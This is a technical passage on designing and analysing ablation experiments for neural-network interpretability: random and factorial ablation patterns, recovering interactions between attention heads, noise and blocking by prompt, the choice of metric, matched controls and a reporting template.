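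Random patterns don't always take fewer runs than single ablations. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) fitted a separate linear model for each image to random ablations of ResNet-50, an image classifier. They used 100,000 patterns for 22,720 convolutional filters, with 5% of the filters ablated in each pattern. The fitted scores had an average correlation of 0.65 with the effects of new random ablations, compared with 0.34 for scores from single ablations. If 0.65 is typical, the linear model explains about 42% of the variance between patterns. The other 58% could come from interactions or from errors in estimating so many coefficients.

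In ANOVA terms, the regression estimates each component's main-effect coefficient at the p used to draw the patterns, while a single ablation gives it at p = 0. Shah and colleagues tested their predictions on patterns with about the same p as those used for fitting, which gave the regression an advantage. For a smaller classifier, the regression's average correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when they raised the share of ablated filters from 10% to 15%.

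The best ablation rate p depends on what the analyst wants to predict. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tried ablating between 12.5% and 87.5% of heads at once. At rates above 50%, the method needed fewer heads to reach the same faithfulness and completeness. Bair and colleagues recommend low rates because ablating too many heads damages performance generally and obscures individual effects. The disagreement may arise because Bair and colleagues tested their selections by ablating five heads in an intact model, whereas faithfulness tests usually keep the selected heads and ablate the rest. High rates are closer to the second test.

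Low ablation rates make interactions almost impossible to detect, because few patterns ablate the same components together. The next table gives the expected number of patterns that ablate a particular pair or triple. It includes Butler and colleagues' experiment on attention heads and two sets of patterns from a stress test by Quirke, both described below.

| Study | Components | Share ablated | Patterns | With a given pair ablated | With a given triple ablated |
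|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bair and colleagues | 1,024 heads | 2% | 100 | 0.04 | Under 0.001 |
| Quirke, 32 heads at a time | 1,024 heads | 3.1% | 256 | 0.24 | 0.007 |
| Quirke, 8 heads at a time | 1,024 heads | 0.8% | 1,024 | 0.05 | Under 0.001 |
| Shah and colleagues | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 | 250 | 12.5 |
| Butler and colleagues | 96 heads | 50% | 5,000 | 1,250 | 625 |

With Bair and colleagues' settings, the three interchangeable heads would almost certainly never be ablated together, so the regression would give all three a coefficient of zero. Their method works well for finding heads that matter when the rest of the model is nearly intact, but a head it doesn't identify could still have a substitute.

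### Recovering interactions

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) deliberately uses aliasing to recover interactions. The method runs a small fraction of the patterns, so each measured contrast is the sum of many aliased coefficients. If most coefficients are near zero, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient. The method then repeats the fraction with chosen switches reversed. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the reversed switches, so the sequence of sign changes identifies the set. The two halves of the three-head experiment use the same principle, since BC changes sign relative to A between them.

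An error-correcting code, a scheme for recovering messages sent over noisy channels, determines which switches to reverse. With the paper's settings, the method takes about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n runs for n components. GPT-2 small's 144 heads would therefore take about 27,500 runs, far fewer than testing all triples but more than testing all pairs. Kang and colleagues applied the method to words and sentences in prompts, not to heads.

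Butler and colleagues reduce the number of runs about tenfold by relying on heredity. They fit boosted decision trees to random patterns and then extract the interaction coefficients from the trees. A tree splits on one component at a time, so it finds an interaction more easily when its components also have lower-order effects. The trees performed worse in simulations with a few five-way interactions and no lower-order effects.

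They also tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with multiple-choice questions about US history. In each of three groups of three layers, they ran 5,000 random patterns over 96 heads, which took about 2.5 hours on one GPU. They used the fitted coefficients to choose which heads to keep. Models pruned this way were more accurate on held-out questions than models pruned with a Lasso that ignored interactions, so the estimated interactions had some predictive value.

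Interactions between heads, especially those in the same layer, accounted for a larger share of the variance in later layers. Part of the same-layer interaction may come from the method. After ablating heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the layer's combined output to compensate for the missing ones. When 16 of a layer's 32 heads remain, ablating one more multiplies the outputs of the others by 16/15, an increase of about 7%. This scaling makes the heads' effects depend on one another even if the network would otherwise add them. It doesn't explain why the share rises in later layers, because the researchers applied the same scaling in every layer.

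Bair and colleagues compared the two approaches on maths heads and found that their method worked about as well with 300 patterns as ProxySPEX did with 500. The ProxySPEX search covered only 96 heads and used a tenth of the patterns in the original experiment. The comparison also scored each method by the damage from ablating its top five heads, so it didn't test whether either method recovered interactions correctly.

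### A stress test with three designs

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, combined single ablations, random patterns and complete tables in a study of three trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. The models answered six types of question, including arithmetic, dates and properties of digits. Quirke first zero-ablated heads one at a time and, for each model and question type, chose the five heads whose ablation most selectively damaged the answers. Ablating those five together mainly damaged the intended question type in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and question type.

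Two sets of random patterns provided a cross-check. One had 256 patterns that ablated 32 heads each. The other had 1,024 patterns that ablated only 8 each, to reduce the general damage from large ablations. In a model with 1,024 heads, both designs ablate each head about eight times, but the second takes four times as many runs. Quirke reports the results of both together. The random patterns recovered the dominant head for arithmetic in Qwen and the top head for digits in Llama, but not all of the five-head sets.

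Quirke ablated all 31 nonempty subsets of each selected set of five heads. Together with the intact model, these runs make a full factorial. Arithmetic in Qwen depended mostly on one head, whereas digits in Llama relied on all five. The table compares joint and single effects for arithmetic and digits, measured as drops in the log-probability of the right answer, in nats.

| Model and task | Sum of five single drops | Joint drop | Joint drop as a share of the sum |
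|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, arithmetic | 0.385 | 0.364 | 95% |
| Qwen, digits | 0.286 | 0.242 | 85% |
| Llama, arithmetic | 0.184 | 0.166 | 90% |
| Llama, digits | 0.631 | 0.545 | 86% |
| Mistral, arithmetic | 1.062 | 0.951 | 90% |
| Mistral, digits | 0.718 | 0.543 | 76% |

Every joint drop is somewhat smaller than the sum of the individual drops, the opposite of what happens with the IOI backups. This may be because Quirke chose heads for their single effects, which tends to exclude backups. A complete table can reveal interactions only among the components selected.

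### A staged plan

These designs work best in sequence, with cheap screens deciding which components deserve a complete table. For GPT-2 small, a plan might look like this:

| Stage | Design | Runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Screen groups | Twelve groups of 12 heads: ablate every single group, pair and triple, then restore each group alone | 312 |
| 2. Run a fraction | Up to 36 heads from the groups that matter: Plackett-Burman design with fold-over | 80 |
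| 3. Complete the table | The ten heads that matter most: all patterns | 1,024 |
| Total | | 1,416 |

The total includes the runs of the intact and fully ablated models and is about a seventh of the number needed to test every pair. The analyst can repeat the first stage with a different grouping in case heads with opposite effects cancelled out. If ablating half of the 36 heads in the second stage destroys the behaviour completely, the runs in that stage can't distinguish the heads. Random patterns with a lower ablation rate would then be better, though they need many more runs to detect redundancy.

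The analyst should use a few extra runs to test the assumptions at each stage. After fitting a model to the fraction, the analyst can predict the response to patterns outside it and compare the predictions with new runs. The all-off baseline allows this check in Sengupta's study. If the error is large, the analyst has reason to add the other half of the fraction or keep more heads for the final table.

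The complete table gives every main effect and interaction among the ten selected heads, but only with the other 134 intact. If one of those 134 can substitute for a selected head, the table will understate the selected head's importance. Repeating some of the ablation patterns with the most likely substitutes also ablated would test for this.

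## Noise, measurement scale and controls

A complete table for ten heads yields 1,023 main effects and interactions. Some will look large only because of the prompts in the sample, the scale of the metric or general damage to the network. This error comes mainly from the experimenter's choices, since the forward passes add almost no randomness. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, reran three complete ablation experiments and got identical result files apart from the timestamps.

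Estimated effects vary with the sample of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed the exact effect of patching each connection between components of GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. A connection's effect often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With that much variation, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of about 5% of the mean. Fast gradient-based estimates of the same effects often had standard deviations larger than their means, in which case the same relative precision takes at least four times as many prompts.

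Rounding also matters when a contrast is small, because the contrast is a difference between much larger numbers. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which many language models use, stores logits between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so a contrast of 0.05 logits could be entirely rounding error. Repeating the same run doesn't rule this out, because the same rounding recurs. Changing the batch size, as Kadu and colleagues did, or computing in 32 bits is a better check.

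### The precision of an interaction

Suppose an experimenter has N prompts and runs each under only one of the four ablation patterns of two heads, with N/4 prompts for each pattern. The logit difference has standard deviation σ within each pattern. A main effect is the difference between the averages of two halves of the data, so its variance is

σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N.

The four-run contrast adds and subtracts four averages, each with variance σ²/(N/4), so its variance is 16σ²/N and its standard error is 4σ/√N. This is twice the main effect's standard error of 2σ/√N.

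*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) derives the factor of 16 for an interaction half as large as the main effect. Because the interaction also has twice the standard error, its ratio of effect to error is a quarter of the main effect's, and matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times the data. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction, and the interaction estimates that do reach significance are on average more than three times too large. Walwyn and colleagues recount that Neyman raised a similar concern in 1935, calling two-factor interactions "practically undetectable". Yates's factor of one half doesn't help, because it halves both the interaction and its standard error.

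The sixteenfold figure assumes an interaction size that does not hold for redundant heads. In the invented backup pair, the contrast is −1.7 and head A's main effect is −1.05, so detecting the contrast takes only about 1.5 times as much data as detecting the main effect. Head A's effect in the intact model is −0.2, with a standard error of 2.8σ/√N. Measuring this effect with the same relative precision as the contrast would take about 36 times as much data.

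### Prompts as blocks

Field experimenters deal with uneven soil by dividing the land into blocks and growing every treatment in each block. In an ablation experiment, each prompt can serve as a block and receive every ablation pattern. The analyst computes the contrast within each prompt, averages the contrasts, and divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of prompts to get the standard error. The four prompts below are invented and have the same averages as the backup pair.

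| Prompt | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 2.9 | −1.6 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 | −1.9 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.1 | −1.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Average | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 1.0 | −1.7 |

Treating the 16 responses as independent gives a standard error of 1.78, which makes the interaction look like noise. The standard error from the four contrasts is 0.07, because the prompts differ greatly in difficulty but hardly at all in how the two heads interact. Without pairing, the experiment would need about 630 times as many runs to reach the same precision.

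If responses under any two ablation patterns have the same variance σ² and correlation ρ across prompts, the interaction contrast for one prompt has variance 4σ²(1 − ρ). Pairing therefore multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ, so at ρ = 0.9 it needs only a tenth as many runs for the same precision. With pairing, an interaction also no longer reliably has twice the standard error of a main effect. For example, if the effects of two heads add exactly on every prompt, their interaction contrast is always zero and has no sampling error, however much their main effects vary.

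### Templates and donors

Researchers usually generate prompts by filling names and nouns into a few templates, and prompts from one template may be too similar to count as independent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them.

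Suppose a contrast varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, and between prompts from one template by the same amount. With 40 prompts from each of five templates, treating all 200 as independent gives a standard error of 0.05. The correct value is

√(0.5²/5 + 0.5²/200) = 0.23,

and adding prompts to the same five templates can't reduce it below 0.22. An analyst who wants to generalise to new wordings should average within each template first and compute the standard error from the template averages. An analyst interested only in those five templates can treat them as fixed, and should report a contrast for each.

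The evidence on how much wording matters is mixed. Méloux and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuits from paraphrased prompts had an average overlap of 0.80, compared with 0.56 for circuits from bootstrap samples, which draw prompts from the original dataset with replacement. The higher overlap for paraphrases seems to contradict Wu and colleagues, but the paraphrasing test left out subject-verb agreement. Overlap is also a coarse measure, because a small change in a connection's score can move it across the cut-off for inclusion. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. For a factorial experiment, standard errors on the contrasts are more informative than overlap.

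Under resample ablation, results also vary with the choice of donor, and reusing a few donors makes the results for different prompts statistically dependent. For example, a contrast might have a standard deviation of 1 logit between prompts, 1 between donors and 1 for the combination of prompt and donor.

| Design | Runs for each joint pattern | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, each with its own donor | 100 | √(3/100) = 0.17 |
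| 100 prompts, each with the same 10 donors | 1,000 | √(1/100 + 1/10 + 1/1,000) = 0.33 |

The second design is half as precise despite using ten times as many runs, because it samples only ten donors. Treating its 1,000 results as independent would give a standard error of 0.05, about six times too small. Mean ablation has a milder version of this problem because every prompt shares one estimated mean. Resampling the reference prompts and recomputing the mean shows how much this matters.

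### Many effects at once

If none of the 1,023 effects among ten heads were real, a 5% significance test would still flag about 51 of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold from about 2 standard errors to about 4.1. For a less severe correction, the analyst flips the signs of all the effects on randomly chosen prompts, recomputes every average and standard error, and records the largest ratio of average to standard error. After many repetitions, an effect passes if its original ratio exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima. This procedure accounts for correlations between effects but assumes that errors are symmetric around zero. If templates are the units, the analyst flips the signs for whole templates.

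Industrial experimenters often run each combination only once, so they have no replicates for estimating noise. They use half-normal plots, which sort the effects by absolute size and plot them against the sizes expected from pure noise. Inactive effects fall near a straight line through the origin and active ones rise above it. Lenth's method replaces the visual judgement with a calculation:

1. Multiply the median absolute effect by 1.5 to get a first estimate of the standard error.
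2. Drop every effect larger than 2.5 times that estimate.
3. Multiply the median absolute value of the remaining effects by 1.5 to get the pseudo standard error.
4. Multiply the result by a critical value of the t-distribution. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for the effects plots in Analyze Factorial Design* sets the degrees of freedom at a third of the number of effects.

The factor of 1.5 works because the median absolute value of normal noise is about two thirds of its standard deviation.

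This calculation fails when components are redundant, because it assumes that most effects are near zero. In the three-head example used for Yates's algorithm, the absolute effects are 0.40 (three times), 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 and 1.20. The pseudo standard error is 1.5 × 0.45 = 0.675, and with seven effects the margin is 3.76 × 0.675 = 2.54. The method would therefore declare all seven effects inactive, even though the responses contain no noise. According to JMP's *Statistical Details for Lenth's Pseudo-Standard Error* (2026), the contrasts must also be independent and have a common variance. Effects measured on the same prompts generally meet neither condition.

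Lenth's method suits architecture experiments with one training run per configuration better than ablations, where prompts or templates supply replicates. A half-normal plot can still help with ablations. Groemping (2015) recommends adding points for the replicate error to the plot so that the experimenter can check whether the replication was adequate.

### An interaction can depend on the scale

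Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference, so that it is 4 with both heads intact, 2 with either one ablated and 0 with both ablated. The interaction contrast is 0 − 2 − 2 + 4 = 0. If the model chooses between only two answers, the corresponding probabilities of the right answer are 0.982, 0.881, 0.881 and 0.500, and their contrast is −0.280. On the probability scale, the heads look like backups for each other. The probability contrast also depends on the model's baseline logit difference.

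| Logit differences: neither, one, both ablated | Probabilities | Contrast in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.982, 0.881, 0.500 | −0.280 |
| 2, 0, −2 | 0.881, 0.500, 0.119 | 0 |
| 0, −2, −4 | 0.500, 0.119, 0.018 | +0.280 |

The same two heads look redundant on an easy prompt, independent on a harder one and dependent on the hardest.

Some interactions disappear under an increasing transformation of the metric, which stretches or compresses the scale without changing the order of the responses. Such a transformation exists for any pair of heads where ablating either one lowers the metric, whether the other is intact or ablated. Even the backup pair's interaction disappears if its responses of 1.0, 2.8, 2.9 and 3.0 are mapped to 0, 1, 2 and 3, because the contrast becomes 0 − 1 − 2 + 3 = 0.

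Backup head 11.2 is an example of a reversal, since ablating it raises the average logit difference when the Name Movers are intact and lowers it when they are ablated. An increasing transformation of the metric can't remove a reversal on a single prompt, but it can change which of two averages is larger. The strongest evidence is therefore a reversal that occurs within most prompts.

Some scales are better than others, even though most interactions can in principle be removed by changing the scale. The logit difference is roughly linear in the residual stream, so heads that write to the output independently should have nearly additive effects in logits, and a departure from additivity is evidence about the network. There is no comparable reason to expect additive effects on probability, or on the relabelled scale that makes the backup pair's effects add.

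### Choosing a metric

The table applies four metrics to the two additive heads, again with only two possible answers.

| Metric | Neither | One ablated | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-probability of the right answer | −0.018 | −0.127 | −0.693 | −0.457 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.500 | −0.280 |
| KL divergence from the intact model | 0 | 0.073 | 0.603 | +0.457 |

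Log-probability levels off once the right answer is the model's top choice, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn, so the first ablation seems to do little. Probability levels off at both ends. KL divergence measures how far the whole output distribution has moved, which makes it good at detecting heads that lower the right answer's logit. But it grows roughly with the square of small changes in the logits. Two small, equal changes in the same direction give four times the divergence of either alone, and two opposite changes give none, so KL shows an interaction in both cases even if the logits add. KL can also come out infinite, as Wu and colleagues found for Pythia-160M, because some probabilities round to zero even in 64-bit arithmetic.

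Accuracy is especially likely to make additive effects look like interactions, because it changes only when the logit difference between the right and wrong answers crosses zero. Suppose two heads each add 3 to this difference. If the intact model's logit difference is 4, ablating either head leaves 1 and ablating both leaves −2. Only the joint ablation causes an error, so the heads look like perfect backups. If the intact model's logit difference is 1, ablating either head leaves −2 and ablating both leaves −5. Either ablation alone causes an error, so the heads look like a relay in which both are needed.

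The logit difference can also mislead when an ablation breaks the model. A badly damaged model may give the two answers similar logits, which pulls the difference towards zero. If two ablations each lower it from 4 to 1 and the joint ablation leaves it at 0, the contrast is +2, and general damage looks like serial dependence. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the reverse problem in denoising, where the corrupted model gives the wrong answer a higher logit, so any patch that flattens its output appears to help. They recommend checking the logits of the two answers separately.

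Probability can still add information. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out that it allows comparisons between models whose logits have different scales, and shows whether a change is specific to the answers or affects the whole vocabulary. Choosing between probability and logit difference can also change which part of a prompt seems important. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, the ratio they used to compare token positions favoured the last subject token more strongly with probability (4.33) than with logit difference (1.22).

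An interaction expressed as a share of the single effects can become extremely large when those effects are close to zero, so it is safer to average the contrasts and the single effects first and then divide. Wu and colleagues found a similar problem in a common score for circuits, which divides the circuit's response to a change of prompt by the full model's response. For one prompt, the error in this ratio was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 connections and rose to about 80 when they enlarged the circuit. Across prompts, extreme scores usually occurred where the full model's response was close to zero.

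### An audit of head ablation

Huang's study shows how much these choices can change a result. It began with an error in existing code for GPT-2 small. An attention layer concatenates its heads' outputs and then mixes them through a matrix called the output projection. The code zeroed a head-sized slice of the layer's output after this mixing, which removed part of every head's contribution. The correct method is to zero the head's output before the projection.

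Huang compared the two methods on a copying task, in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and should produce the fourth. The two methods' effects had a correlation of 0.057 across the 144 heads, and their top five heads did not overlap. In a factorial experiment, the faulty method would measure interactions between arbitrary slices of the stream and attribute them to heads. Huang's code tests that an ablation changes only the requested slice and that removing the ablation restores the original output.

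Accuracy was of little use on either of the study's tasks. The model scored 99.5% on copying, where ablations could change its confidence without changing many answers, and 0.0% on simple addition, where they couldn't lower the score at all. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer. Ablating the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying prompts lowered it by an average of 0.412 nats on 100 other prompts. Across 1,000 random draws of five heads, the average drop was 0.029 nats, and no draw had as large an effect as the selected heads. When the draws came from the same layers as the selected heads, the average drop was 0.051 nats.

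These comparisons show that the selected heads matter more than most, but not that they specialise in copying. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on addition by 0.139 nats, a difference that 7.8% of random draws matched or exceeded. In a larger run that Huang had committed to in advance, the difference fell to 0.056 nats, and 27.4% of random draws matched or exceeded it. On DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the faulty method again selected entirely different heads, and the selected heads did affect copying more than addition (p = 0.001). The evidence for specialisation therefore differs between the two models. Addition is also a weak comparison task, because a model that can't do it may have no addition mechanism to damage.

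Huang formed the random sets by averaging existing single-head effects, which required no extra runs. This method doesn't work for studying interactions, because every control set needs its own joint ablations.

### What to match in a control

Removing any large set of components does some general damage, so a control set should match the selected set in the properties that cause it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, matched random sets to circuits on both the number and type of components. Type matters because MLP blocks made up about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of a circuit. On most of their six tasks, ablating the circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating a matched random set.

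They then ablated circuits found for other tasks, a much harder test. With one method of finding circuits, ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more task-specific. A random control can therefore confirm that a set of heads and MLP blocks matters without showing that it is specific to the task.

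The number of control sets also matters. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) used five random sets per test and expressed each result in standard deviations of the control effects. For one group of heads in Pythia 1B, the same ablation scored 1.95 when measured by the model's loss and −52.5 when measured by the logit of the correct token. Another model had a score of 36 because the five controls happened to have almost identical effects. A standard deviation estimated from five values is imprecise, and ranking an ablation against five controls cannot give a p-value below 1/6. Effects reported in logits or nats, with each control shown separately, would be easier to interpret.

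For a pair of heads, the best control is a sample of other pairs from the same layers with similar single effects. Matching on layers accounts for serial dependence, and matching on single effects accounts for the general damage each ablation does. With 99 control pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and the controls require at most 297 ablated runs per prompt.

### A reporting template

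Under reporting guidelines for factorial clinical trials, which Walwyn and colleagues endorse, researchers should report the interaction and its precision for every main comparison. Reports of ablation studies need more detail because ablations are less standardized than drugs. The template below complements Kadu and colleagues' checklist for patching evidence, and its last column describes a hypothetical experiment.

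| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | The components, and where in the computation the ablation acts | Heads 9.9 and 10.2, before the output projection |
| Levels | The settings of each component, and whether later components recompute | Intact or ablated; later components recompute |
| Replacement values | The type of ablation, and the source and sharing of donors | Resample ablation; a different donor prompt for each test prompt, shared by both heads |
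| Patterns run | Which combinations, on which prompts | All four on every prompt |
| Anchor or weights | The starting state for dividends, or the ablation probability p for ANOVA | Contrast from the intact model; main effects at p = 1/2 |
| Unit | What the standard errors treat as independent, and how many effects the analyst tested | 20 templates with 30 prompts each; one contrast |
| Scale | The metric, its range across patterns, and whether the result holds on another scale | Logit difference, with the two answers' logits also shown separately |
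| Controls | How the analyst selected and matched them, and on which prompts | 99 pairs matched on layer and single effects, tested on prompts not used for selection |
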